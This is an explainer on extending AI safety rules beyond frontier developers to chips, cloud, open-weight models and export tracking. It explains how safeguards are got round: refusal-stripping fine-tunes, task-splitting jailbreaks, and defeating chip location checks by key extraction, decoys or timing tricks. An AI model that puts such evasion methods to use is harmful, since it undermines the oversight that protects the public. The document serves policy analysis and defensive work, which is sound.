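# AI safety requirements beyond frontier developers: chips, cloud, open-weight models and other infrastructure

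## Why safeguards at AI developers can leave gaps

AI safety laws aim to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Most of the rules in force in 2026 bind frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Focusing on these companies is practical because training such a model takes so much money and equipment that a small number of companies do nearly all of it (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, *Position*, 2026), and they can test and restrict a model before anyone outside uses it.

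A person, group or state that wants to use AI to cause harm may be able to avoid frontier AI developers altogether, because some capable models are free to download and processing power is available to rent. This is why people in AI policy disagree about whether safety requirements should also apply to chipmakers, cloud companies, websites that distribute models, app stores, payment companies, DNA suppliers and the people who maintain widely used software.

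### The supply chain, from chip to target

Training and running an AI model requires processing power, called compute, which specialised chips supply. Developers either buy these chips or rent time on them over the internet from cloud providers, companies with data centres full of computers. Developers then train the model on a very large body of data by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the output is useful. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

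The developer may then keep the weights on servers it controls and sell access through a chat page or a programming interface, so that every request passes through its own machines. Or it may publish the weights, making the model an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. People usually download these models from a hosting site such as Hugging Face. Other companies build applications on both kinds of model, app stores distribute the applications, and payment companies process the payments. The last point in this chain is the target of an attack, which may be digital, such as a company's network, or physical. A physical attack often requires materials from a supplier, such as synthetic DNA.

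Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe much the same chain from compute to end user and note that one company can occupy several places in it. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and runs a store for applications built on them. A rule therefore works better when it applies to an activity, such as hosting models or renting out chips, than when it applies to a type of company.

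### What developers' safeguards do

Safeguards are measures that keep a model from helping with harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, sorts them by when they operate. During development, a company can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests and resist known tricks for getting round its refusals. Once the model is in service, the company can filter what users type and what the model returns, watch accounts for signs of misuse, and close them.

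None of these safeguards is reliable alone. Users still get harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting a dangerous task into steps that look innocent. The success rate of such attacks had been falling, but Bengio and colleagues still called it relatively high in February 2026. Their remedy is to combine several imperfect safeguards, so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

But most of these safeguards run on the developer's servers, so filters, monitoring and account bans don't protect a copy of the model running on someone else's computer. The only safeguards left in that copy come from its training, and fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a small dataset, can remove much of their effect. Research that Williams and colleagues review found that fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals at relatively low cost while leaving its abilities largely intact. Careful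 selection of training data holds up better, because fine-tuning can't unlock dangerous knowledge that the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues count it among the more useful methods for open-weight models, though selection errors and the volume of data limit it.

### Whom current law binds

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report with every new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic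 risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definitions match California's almost word for word, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

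Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. It was the third state to pass such a law and the first to require outside audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish their frameworks from 2028 and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply.

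The European Union's AI Act covers more models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as "general-purpose" from 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the American figure, and is presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10^25. Providers of models above the higher threshold must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the weights, even if they publish the model as open source. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

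Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads the three state laws as covering any frontier developer in the world whose models are accessible to users in those states. But only a handful of models had exceeded 10^26 operations at the time of that analysis, with about 30 projected to do so by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. All four laws also attach their main duties to whoever trains a model or places it on the market, so a company that only makes chips, rents them out or processes payments has no duties under them. California's legislators found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

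### The argument for going further

The case for requirements beyond developers has four premises:

1. Some malicious actors can get a capable model outside its developer's control.
2. To do harm with it, they still depend on other firms, for hardware, hosting, payment or materials.
3. Some of those firms are chokepoints: steps in a supply chain that many users must pass and few firms control.
4. Requirements at those chokepoints would reduce harm at an acceptable cost.

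If all four premises hold, safety requirements should reach at least some firms that do not train frontier models. They need not cover every layer, because the argument could hold for DNA suppliers but not for cloud providers. Most of the disagreement is about the last premise, though the others need evidence too.

There are four main ways to get around a developer's safeguards. The easiest is to download an open-weight model and remove its refusals, which produces what users call an uncensored model. European law barely regulates the person who does this. The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, but Williams and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. If cost is roughly proportional to compute, removing safeguards typically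 uses less than a thirtieth of the compute needed to reach the legal threshold. The California and New York definitions seem to have the same effect, because they depend on how much computing power a person uses, or intends to use, to train the model.

Stealing the weights of a closed model takes more skill. The state laws mainly try to prevent theft, by requiring a large developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased weights. They offer little after a theft has happened. Unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident in its own right only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then the thief has already had use of the model.

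A malicious actor can also turn to a careless developer, or to one based in a country where American and European regulators have little leverage. A statute may cover such a company, but regulators can enforce a fine only if they can reach its assets or customers. A developer's duties can also depend on its size. New York first defined large frontier developers by the compute they used, then switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains. The change narrowed the group that carries the heavier duties.

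The last route is to train a model oneself. At full frontier scale, this is realistic for hardly anyone except states and very rich organisations, but there are cheaper versions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how a developer can produce a model with frontier capabilities while staying under a legal compute threshold. The developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or use unusually large amounts of compute when running the finished model.

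It is less clear how much harm comes through these routes. In 2025 Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce". They suggested that this may partly be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm, and because press reports seldom identify the underlying model. In one of the best-documented attacks, in autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built its hacking system on Claude Code, a product of the frontier developer Anthropic, which disrupted the campaign and published an account of it. The group was capable and had other options, but it still chose a service whose developer was in a position to notice the misuse. That supports keeping strong duties on developers, but it is little evidence of what will happen once freely available models are good enough for the same job.

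### Capability added after a model leaves its developer

In a June 2026 paper, Goemans and colleagues argue that a growing share of AI capability comes from sources other than training. They call these additions "non-model gains". Most current law rests on the assumption that training largely fixes what a model can do, so that testing before release reveals its dangers.

One way to improve a model's performance without changing its weights is to use more compute per question at run time. The model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and combine the attempts. With one such technique, a Qwen model with only four billion parameters performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5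 times as much text.

Another source is the scaffold, the software around a model that calls it repeatedly, gives it tools such as a web browser or a debugger, stores its intermediate results and sometimes runs several copies together. Google's Big Sleep, a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to the software's maintainers. Outsiders have since built comparable systems for finding flaws. Goemans and colleagues add a third source, restricted assets such as classified data or unpublished information on pathogens, but only the few organisations that hold those assets can use them.

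Davidson and colleagues, whose work both Goemans and Williams draw on, proposed a way to measure such improvements. If a technique lifts a model trained with compute *C* to a score that would otherwise have required training compute of *kC*, its "compute-equivalent gain" is *k*. For most of the techniques they studied, *k* was above 5, and for many it was above 20. With a gain of 20, a model trained with 10^25 operations performs like one trained with 2 × 10^26 on the benchmark used to measure the gain. That is twice the level at which the American state laws begin to apply, but the model's legal status doesn't change, because those laws count the original training run and the developer's later modifications and not the compute used when users run the model. Ansari finds that the EU's thresholds also leave out this compute.

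The calculation makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. A gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another, let alone to a real attack, and frontier developers apply the same techniques to their own stronger models. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the striking demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier, so controlling the underlying model may still matter most. They respond that even if the best systems stay ahead, the level of capability available to everyone keeps rising, and so does the number of people who could do serious damage.

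Whether that answer succeeds depends on the harm. If a task has a fixed difficulty, such as producing a known toxin, the existence of better models elsewhere does not reduce the risk. If attackers and defenders compete, as they do over software flaws, the lead of the best models may protect defenders who have access to them. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, a frontier developer with an interest in what gets regulated next. They want other measures added, though, and do not ask for lighter duties on developers.

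Capability gains from outside the model have mixed implications for who else should carry duties. Heavy computation at run time needs chips, which strengthens the case for rules on cloud providers. But a scaffold is only software, so once somebody publishes the recipe, it spreads freely and no firm can stop it.

### Four objections

Some critics accept that gaps exist but still think regulating the developer is the most efficient way to close them. Frontier developers are few, well funded and familiar with their own models, while thousands of companies and individuals modify models. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by 2025. Williams and colleagues warn that regulating such a varied group directly would burden small firms most and strain any regulator. They would rather require the original developer to anticipate modification, for example by testing before release what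 a fine-tuned version could do. This is persuasive for closed models, but they acknowledge that many of the possible duties are impractical for open-weight models because the developer can't monitor or recall downloaded copies. They leave open whether hosting platforms need their own rules.

Rules at the chokepoints may also achieve little because they are too easy to evade. Developers keep compressing models to fit on consumer hardware, and a person who runs one at home needs no cloud provider. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI at run time and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial use, but none was adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These are largely one researcher's judgements; a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that a control's value depends on who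 is trying to evade it. A control that a foreign intelligence service can easily evade may still stop lone amateurs, who are much more numerous.

Another worry is that the controls could reduce customers' privacy and concentrate power. A cloud provider that must detect misuse has to look at what its customers are doing. One proposal is a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which would require providers to verify who a customer is before and while serving them, as banks must. Goemans and colleagues, who are sympathetic to oversight of the cloud, note that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, judged KYC for cloud providers incompatible with other rules, such as those on privacy. Reading the content of customers' work would be more intrusive, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable. The controls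 could also favour large companies, which can absorb the cost of licences and compliance departments more easily than small competitors can. A developer that must answer for every modification also has a reason to forbid modification outright. These objections apply even if the controls work, because more effective controls let intermediaries learn more about their customers and decide more about what they can do.

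Finally, the effort might do more good if it went into resilience, the capacity of possible targets to prevent, withstand and recover from attacks, whatever tools the attacker has. Repairing a software flaw stops attackers from exploiting it whether they use a stolen model, an uncensored model or no model at all, and the repair does not require inspecting a stranger's computing. Goemans and colleagues regard resilience as a complement to controls on AI, needed because those controls will miss some attacks and may take years to mature. A critic could argue that, if the controls are bound to miss some attacks, the money should go to protecting the targets first. The strength of that argument depends on the target. Maintainers can patch software, but there is no equivalent fix for a person whose photograph someone wants to turn into pornography. The two approaches also sometimes overlap, as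 when a DNA supplier screens its orders, which both protects the public and restricts access to materials an attacker might need.

### Five questions for each case

Arguments about "the supply chain" in general cannot settle these disputes, because the layers differ so much in how many firms they contain and in how easily a customer can go elsewhere. Seven cases, from the chip to the target of an attack, allow a closer test. The same five questions apply to each:

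1. What does the requirement oblige someone to do? Reporting a chip's location, checking a customer's identity and refusing an order are very different burdens.
2. Whom does it bind, and which firms in the same line of business does it leave out?
3. How well does it hold against a determined adversary? The answer may differ for an individual, an organised criminal group and a state.
4. What does it cost honest users, in money, delay, privacy or lost access?
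5. Who enforces it, and can that body detect a violation and punish it, including abroad?

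## Tracking where AI chips go: the US Chip Security Act

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China through export controls, laws that require a government licence to send certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls. But after a licensed sale, a buyer in an approved country can ship the chips to China. The Chip Security Act, a bill close to passage in early December 2026, would require a way to check where exported chips go after they are sold.

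### How restricted chips reach China

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some chips directly to the companies that use them. Many others go through firms such as Super Micro and Dell, which build them into servers, or through a few large distributors that supply small resellers around the world. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for what a reseller does unless they have "knowledge" that it intends to divert the chips. Warning signs in a transaction create a duty to ask questions, and a seller can't avoid that duty by telling its staff not to find out. Foreign resellers are also liable under American law, but trying them usually requires extradition.

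In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with exploiting this arrangement. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager for the company in Taiwan, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The indictment, as described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, alleges that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers in its own name, with false documents describing it as the final user. The servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan and on to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

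The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of them reached China between late April and mid-May 2025, but they do not give a figure for the full two years.

Both the manufacturer and the Commerce Department went to look for the servers. Prosecutors say the conspirators prepared by filling a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Security cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers from the real servers and move them onto the replicas. Avellar and Grunewald write that, according to the indictment, one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection.

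Prosecutors unsealed a new version of the indictment on 8 December 2026, according to *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report in Gulf News. The new version adds a fourth defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, and alleges that he worked on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, to pay for servers and coordinate their shipment to China. It also alleges that Megaspeed, which "purports to provide legitimate cloud computing services", helps divert Nvidia technology to China.

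Much of this is still unsettled. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026, but Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang is a fugitive, and Shao is believed to be in China. Super Micro is not a defendant, as it said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), and prosecutors say the men misled the company. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed calls its business lawful, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December 2026 that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted its chips.

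Even so, the case is a useful test for any tracking rule. If the allegations are true, the people behind the scheme had a senior ally at an American manufacturer, forged the paperwork, and had planned how to handle anyone who came to count the machines.

### What the Act would require

The fullest public version of the Act is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an addition to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Its main requirement takes effect one year after enactment, when the Commerce Secretary must start requiring a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism can be any method of reliably verifying whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms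 embargo, such as China, or any other country the Secretary adds.

The text accepts several methods:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic attestations that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company or another that the Secretary considers reliable, provided that an American company or its subsidiary keeps continuous and secure control of them;
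- "ping-based" location checks, in which a trusted server exchanges messages with the chip;
- any other method, or combination, that gives the Secretary "significant confidence" that the chip has not been diverted.

The Secretary may require different methods for different regions and companies. A seller to a long-standing customer in Germany might only have to collect attestations, while a new reseller in Malaysia might have to accept location checks.

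The requirements cover data-centre chips and servers that are already under export controls. They exclude consumer graphics cards, ordinary processors and all chips inside the United States. They also exempt factories that make chips to another company's design, so the burden would fall mainly on designers such as Nvidia and AMD and on the firms that export their products. A public consultation would settle exactly which firms must do what.

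Under the June text of the Act, the Commerce Department's final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a chip goes missing, but it doesn't have to. Summaries of the Act often mention this duty. If the rule includes it, companies would have to report any sign of tampering and any chip whose location they have failed to confirm after a reasonable time for repairs. The Secretary would also gain the power to keep a register of every covered chip abroad, with its location and current user, and to make anyone in the supply chain provide the information. A violation would count as a breach of the main export control statute. Conspiring to breach that statute carries up to 20 years in prison.

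The Act's limit on kill switches, which are features that let someone disable a chip remotely, is also narrow. Nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require one, or to require any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions or calls for physical changes to hardware. The Act therefore could not serve as a mandate for kill switches, but it does not forbid them, and it leaves the Secretary's other powers untouched.

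The Secretary can also soften the central duty in several ways. The duty applies only "to the extent consistent with" recommendations that the Commerce Department itself must send to Congress within 210 days. The committee version from March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), had required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The Secretary may also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and foreign chips outside the rules have become plentiful. The Secretary has up to two years to finish a first study of stronger mechanisms and up to two more to impose them.

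### From committee to the defence bill

Lawmakers introduced the Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges. In July supporters moved to add it and two other export control bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Chinese government criticised the plan.

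The defence bill met unusually strong opposition in 2026 for reasons unrelated to chips. The House passed its version on 22 July by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The vote was close because most Democrats opposed the war in Iran. Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before. In 2025, Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign, with White House support, to remove a related measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill.

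The campaign did not succeed a second time. According to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee approved all three export control bills shortly before Huang's public hearing in early December, and the House included them in its final version of the defence bill. As of 9 December 2026, neither chamber had voted on that version, but Congress was expected to pass it within days. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) describes the defence bill as taking "language from" the Chip Security Act, so details may differ from the June text. If the President signs the bill in December 2026, a one-year deadline would make the first binding requirements due in December 2027.

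### Measuring distance by delay

Of the methods in the Act, the ping-based check is the newest, and most of the technical argument is about it. Engineers call it delay-based location verification. It works as follows:

1. Before the sale, the manufacturer gives each chip its own secret cryptographic key and keeps the information needed to recognise signatures made with that key.
2. A "landmark" server, at a known and trusted location, sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number, and starts a timer.
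3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied, and stops the timer. The elapsed time sets a maximum distance.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can record an old reply and play it back.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Because the signal travels both ways, a reply received *t* milliseconds after the challenge was sent means that the chip is at most 100*t* km away. Suppose a server in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in a data centre just over the Malaysian border. A reply after 3 milliseconds places the chip within 300 km, which rules out China. If smugglers had taken the chip to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km from Singapore, the signal would need at least 13 milliseconds each way, so the server could not receive a reply in under 26 milliseconds.

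The smugglers can add to this delay by holding the reply back or sending it on a detour, but they can't remove it, because no signal can travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is near the server, but little can be concluded from a slow one, which might be caused by distance, a busy network or deliberate delay. Using several servers can narrow down the location, because the chip must lie within the maximum distance of each server, and the area where these circles overlap can be much smaller than any one circle.

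The speed used to convert time into distance has to be chosen with care. Avellar and Grunewald warn that a smuggler could make a chip seem closer than it is by using private fibre lines, which are faster than the winding routes of the public internet. This works if the verifier assumes typical internet speeds, but not if the verifier assumes the physical maximum. That maximum is higher than the speed of signals in fibre, since radio signals in air travel at close to 300 km per millisecond and could bring the minimum delay for Hong Kong down to about 17 milliseconds. Assuming the higher speed gives the verifier more certainty, but it also makes the circle of possible locations larger.

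The circles can still be small enough for export control. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, though not which of two data centres in the same city it is in.

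The method's main weakness is that it works only if a chip is installed, switched on and connected to a network. It can't check chips on a ship, in a warehouse or in a data centre that its owner has cut off from the internet. In the Super Micro case, the dummies stood in a warehouse that supposedly held the servers. No dummy could have signed a challenge, but the buyer could have explained the lack of a response by saying that the servers were still in their boxes.

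The value of the method therefore depends partly on how the rules treat late or missing replies. If they have no consequences, a smuggler only has to unplug the chip. If every exported chip has to come online by a set date and reply regularly, and the exporter has to report those that don't, a missing reply is a warning sign. This makes the decision whether to require reporting, which the June text leaves to the Commerce Department, more important than it appears.

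### Stolen keys and chip fingerprints

A signature proves only that the reply came from something that holds the chip's key. Someone who extracts the key can put it in a decoy computer near the landmark server and ship the real chip to China, and the decoy will pass every check. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its current key protection to resist an advanced attacker with physical access to the chip. Laboratory tools such as focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes might be able to extract the key. Each chip has its own key, so an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. That is a serious obstacle for a broker with only basic tools, but less of one for a state.

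Tee and Happel propose to identify the chip by its physical quirks instead. No two graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip most used for AI, are manufactured exactly alike. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to read and increase a shared counter over many rounds. Tiny hardware differences affect which part gets there first, so the order of arrival forms a fingerprint. The program also takes a starting number, called a seed, that changes which parts race and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so the verifier can use a new seed each time to prevent old answers from being reused.

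They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented through a cloud service. They ran it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as a registration made before sale and the other two as later checks, then matched each check to the most similar registered fingerprint. A single check identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Running two checks and keeping the better match identified it 100% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

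This result is promising, but the sample was very small. Telling 24 chips apart is much easier than telling hundreds of thousands apart, and Tee and Happel expect larger numbers to require more fingerprints per chip. They also did not establish whether a fingerprint survives transport, ageing or changes in temperature.

Timing may be the harder problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the timing difference between Malaysia and Hong Kong is about 26 milliseconds. An attacker who made the program run 1% faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge this risk and suggest keeping many fingerprinting programs in reserve so that attackers can't prepare for all of them. For now, the method is better suited to identifying a chip than to locating it.

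### How the other checks compare

Avellar and Grunewald rate ten export verification methods that governments or companies could put in place within about a year. The ratings are their own judgements, and Grunewald works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that has promoted location verification since 2024.

| Check | What it involves | Effectiveness | Maturity | Intrusiveness |
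|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Following sample chips through invoices and shipping records | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Visiting and counting the chips | High | Established | Invasive |
| Remote video | Watching through fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
| Guided video tour | Directing staff through the site on a live call | Medium | Relatively established | Relatively invasive |
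| Random return | Ordering the owner to send in particular chips at short notice | High | New | Relatively invasive |
| Delay-based location | Timing replies to landmark servers | High | New | Not invasive |
| Enhanced customer checks | Looking for hidden owners before the sale | Medium | Established | Not invasive |
| Audits of customer checks | Confirming that exporters made those checks | Medium | Relatively established | Not invasive |
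| Business cross-checks | Comparing the declared use with the buyer's line of business | Low | Relatively established | Not invasive |
| Audits of rented computing | Examining what cloud providers supply to customers | Medium | New | Relatively invasive |

Delay-based location is the only check they rate as both highly effective and not invasive. They cite estimates that the software would cost under $1 million to develop and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run. Even the upper annual figure is about a fortieth of the value of the servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025.

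The "high" rating for on-site inspections needs qualifying after the Super Micro case. Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors switch machines on, look for signs of tampering with the stickers and check the identity of the people who meet them. Rehman, who stresses having no legal training, sees a more basic problem in the Act, which calls for "periodic" inspections but doesn't say that they must be unannounced, so a site could have time to prepare. The attestation method could also have failed if it had relied on the word of a seller whose senior vice-president was involved in the scheme. But the method requires an American company to keep continuous control of the chips, which would probably have excluded a sale to an outside buyer in Southeast Asia.

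Random returns deserve more attention. BIS would pick a serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to an American embassy or consulate, a deadline that would be very hard to meet if the chip were in China. Honest owners would face little disruption, since data centres already replace chips. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% a year needed physical replacement. Like inspections, return requests work for chips that are offline or in storage. However, BIS would need a reliable register of who owns which chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

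These strengths and weaknesses are a reason to use the checks together. Location checks can continuously cover every connected chip at little cost, and a failed check or an unexplained lack of response can trigger a return request or an inspection.

### Feasibility and backdoors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The evidence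 is thin because Foster wants the bill to pass, he said Nvidia put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

Nvidia's own products are better evidence. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, it said it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use the tool to combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

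This makes it hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, at least for recent chips in connected data centres. The checks are still untested against people who are trying to defeat them. Nvidia gave no start date for its requirement, and a company's own programme is no substitute for a law, because Nvidia can drop it, exempt a large customer or decide for itself what to report.

The other objection is about security. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors (hidden means of access) because hackers and hostile governments would find them too. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say so. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Buyers in other countries may also hesitate to buy hardware that reports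 to a server under American influence, especially if a rival product does not.

A location check is much more limited than a backdoor. The server sends a number and receives a signed number, and neither message lets the server control the chip or see the customer's data. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the check relies on identification features that advanced chips already have. If the manufacturer published the software that handles the exchange, customers could also inspect it.

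Critics still have reason to worry. The check adds software that handles secret keys and listens for messages from outside, and such software can contain mistakes. A manufacturer that can install it remotely could later install something more intrusive. The June text also allows a register of the location and user of every covered chip abroad, which would be a valuable target for spies. The text says it does not direct the Secretary to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, but it doesn't define the phrase. It expressly requires an analysis of new vulnerabilities only for the later, stronger mechanisms.

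Most honest buyers would probably face only the modest burden of running some software, keeping a record of where their chips are and having an occasional inspection. Some might benefit, because the Act asks the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with these mechanisms. The burden is greater for data centres that stay offline for security reasons, since they would have to accept on-site visits instead.

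### Which malicious actors the Act would hinder

The Act would barely affect individuals who want to misuse AI. It does not cover consumer graphics cards or any chip in the United States. A person can run an uncensored model at home, or rent a few chips for an afternoon, without needing smuggled ones.

The same is true of most criminal groups that would use AI for fraud or hacking. The Act covers where a chip is, not how it is used. A gang in an approved country could run its models on chips that pass every location check.

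Smuggling networks, by contrast, move chips as a business. They need to conceal thousands of machines for months, and each machine would have to keep passing location checks. Brokers who rely on forged papers and dummy servers would have to learn new skills or limit themselves to chips that can plausibly stay offline. They could also turn to the many chips exported before the rules begin, although reselling those abroad later would bring them under the Act as well.

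A few smuggled chips are of little use to a state or large company that wants to train frontier models, and a steady supply of thousands is hard to hide. The Act matters for AI safety, as opposed to trade or military rivalry, because it could slow the growth of frontier developers beyond the reach of American and European regulators. But a state also has the best chance of defeating the checks, by extracting keys or compromising a landmark server. It can also avoid smuggling by buying Chinese chips or by renting American ones in a third country, though BIS restricted such rentals in a separate rule in November 2026.

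Even a successful check detects diversion only after the chip has moved. BIS can learn from it that the chip has probably left Malaysia, which may help investigators find the broker and may lead Nvidia to cut off the buyer. But the chip keeps working in China, because the Act does not require it to stop.

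## Chips that enforce limits on their own use

Proposals more ambitious than the Chip Security Act would change the hardware so that a chip stops working when its owner breaks the rules, or so that it can run only approved programs.

### Programs that carry a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for putting limits in hardware because developers lose control of open-weight models. Restricted releases can also fail. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, someone leaked the weights within a week. If nobody can control which models exist, the remaining option is to control which programs powerful hardware will run.

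Their answer is "provably compliant hardware". Before running a program, it would check for a mathematical proof that the program meets a formal specification, which is a precise statement of what the program may and may not do. The process would have four steps:

1. People agree on the specification and write it in a formal language.
2. A programmer or an AI system writes the program, together with a proof that it always meets the specification.
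3. A small, trusted checker in the hardware goes through the proof.
4. The chip runs the program only if the proof is valid.

The hardware could also check cryptographic signatures to confirm that the right people had approved something. It would also enforce a procedure for changing the rules, such as a vote.

The scheme relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. Finding one can mean searching an enormous number of possibilities, but a complete checker for Metamath, a system that covers mainstream mathematics, takes only about 300 lines of code. The AI that writes the program doesn't have to be trustworthy, because the checker would reject a false proof.

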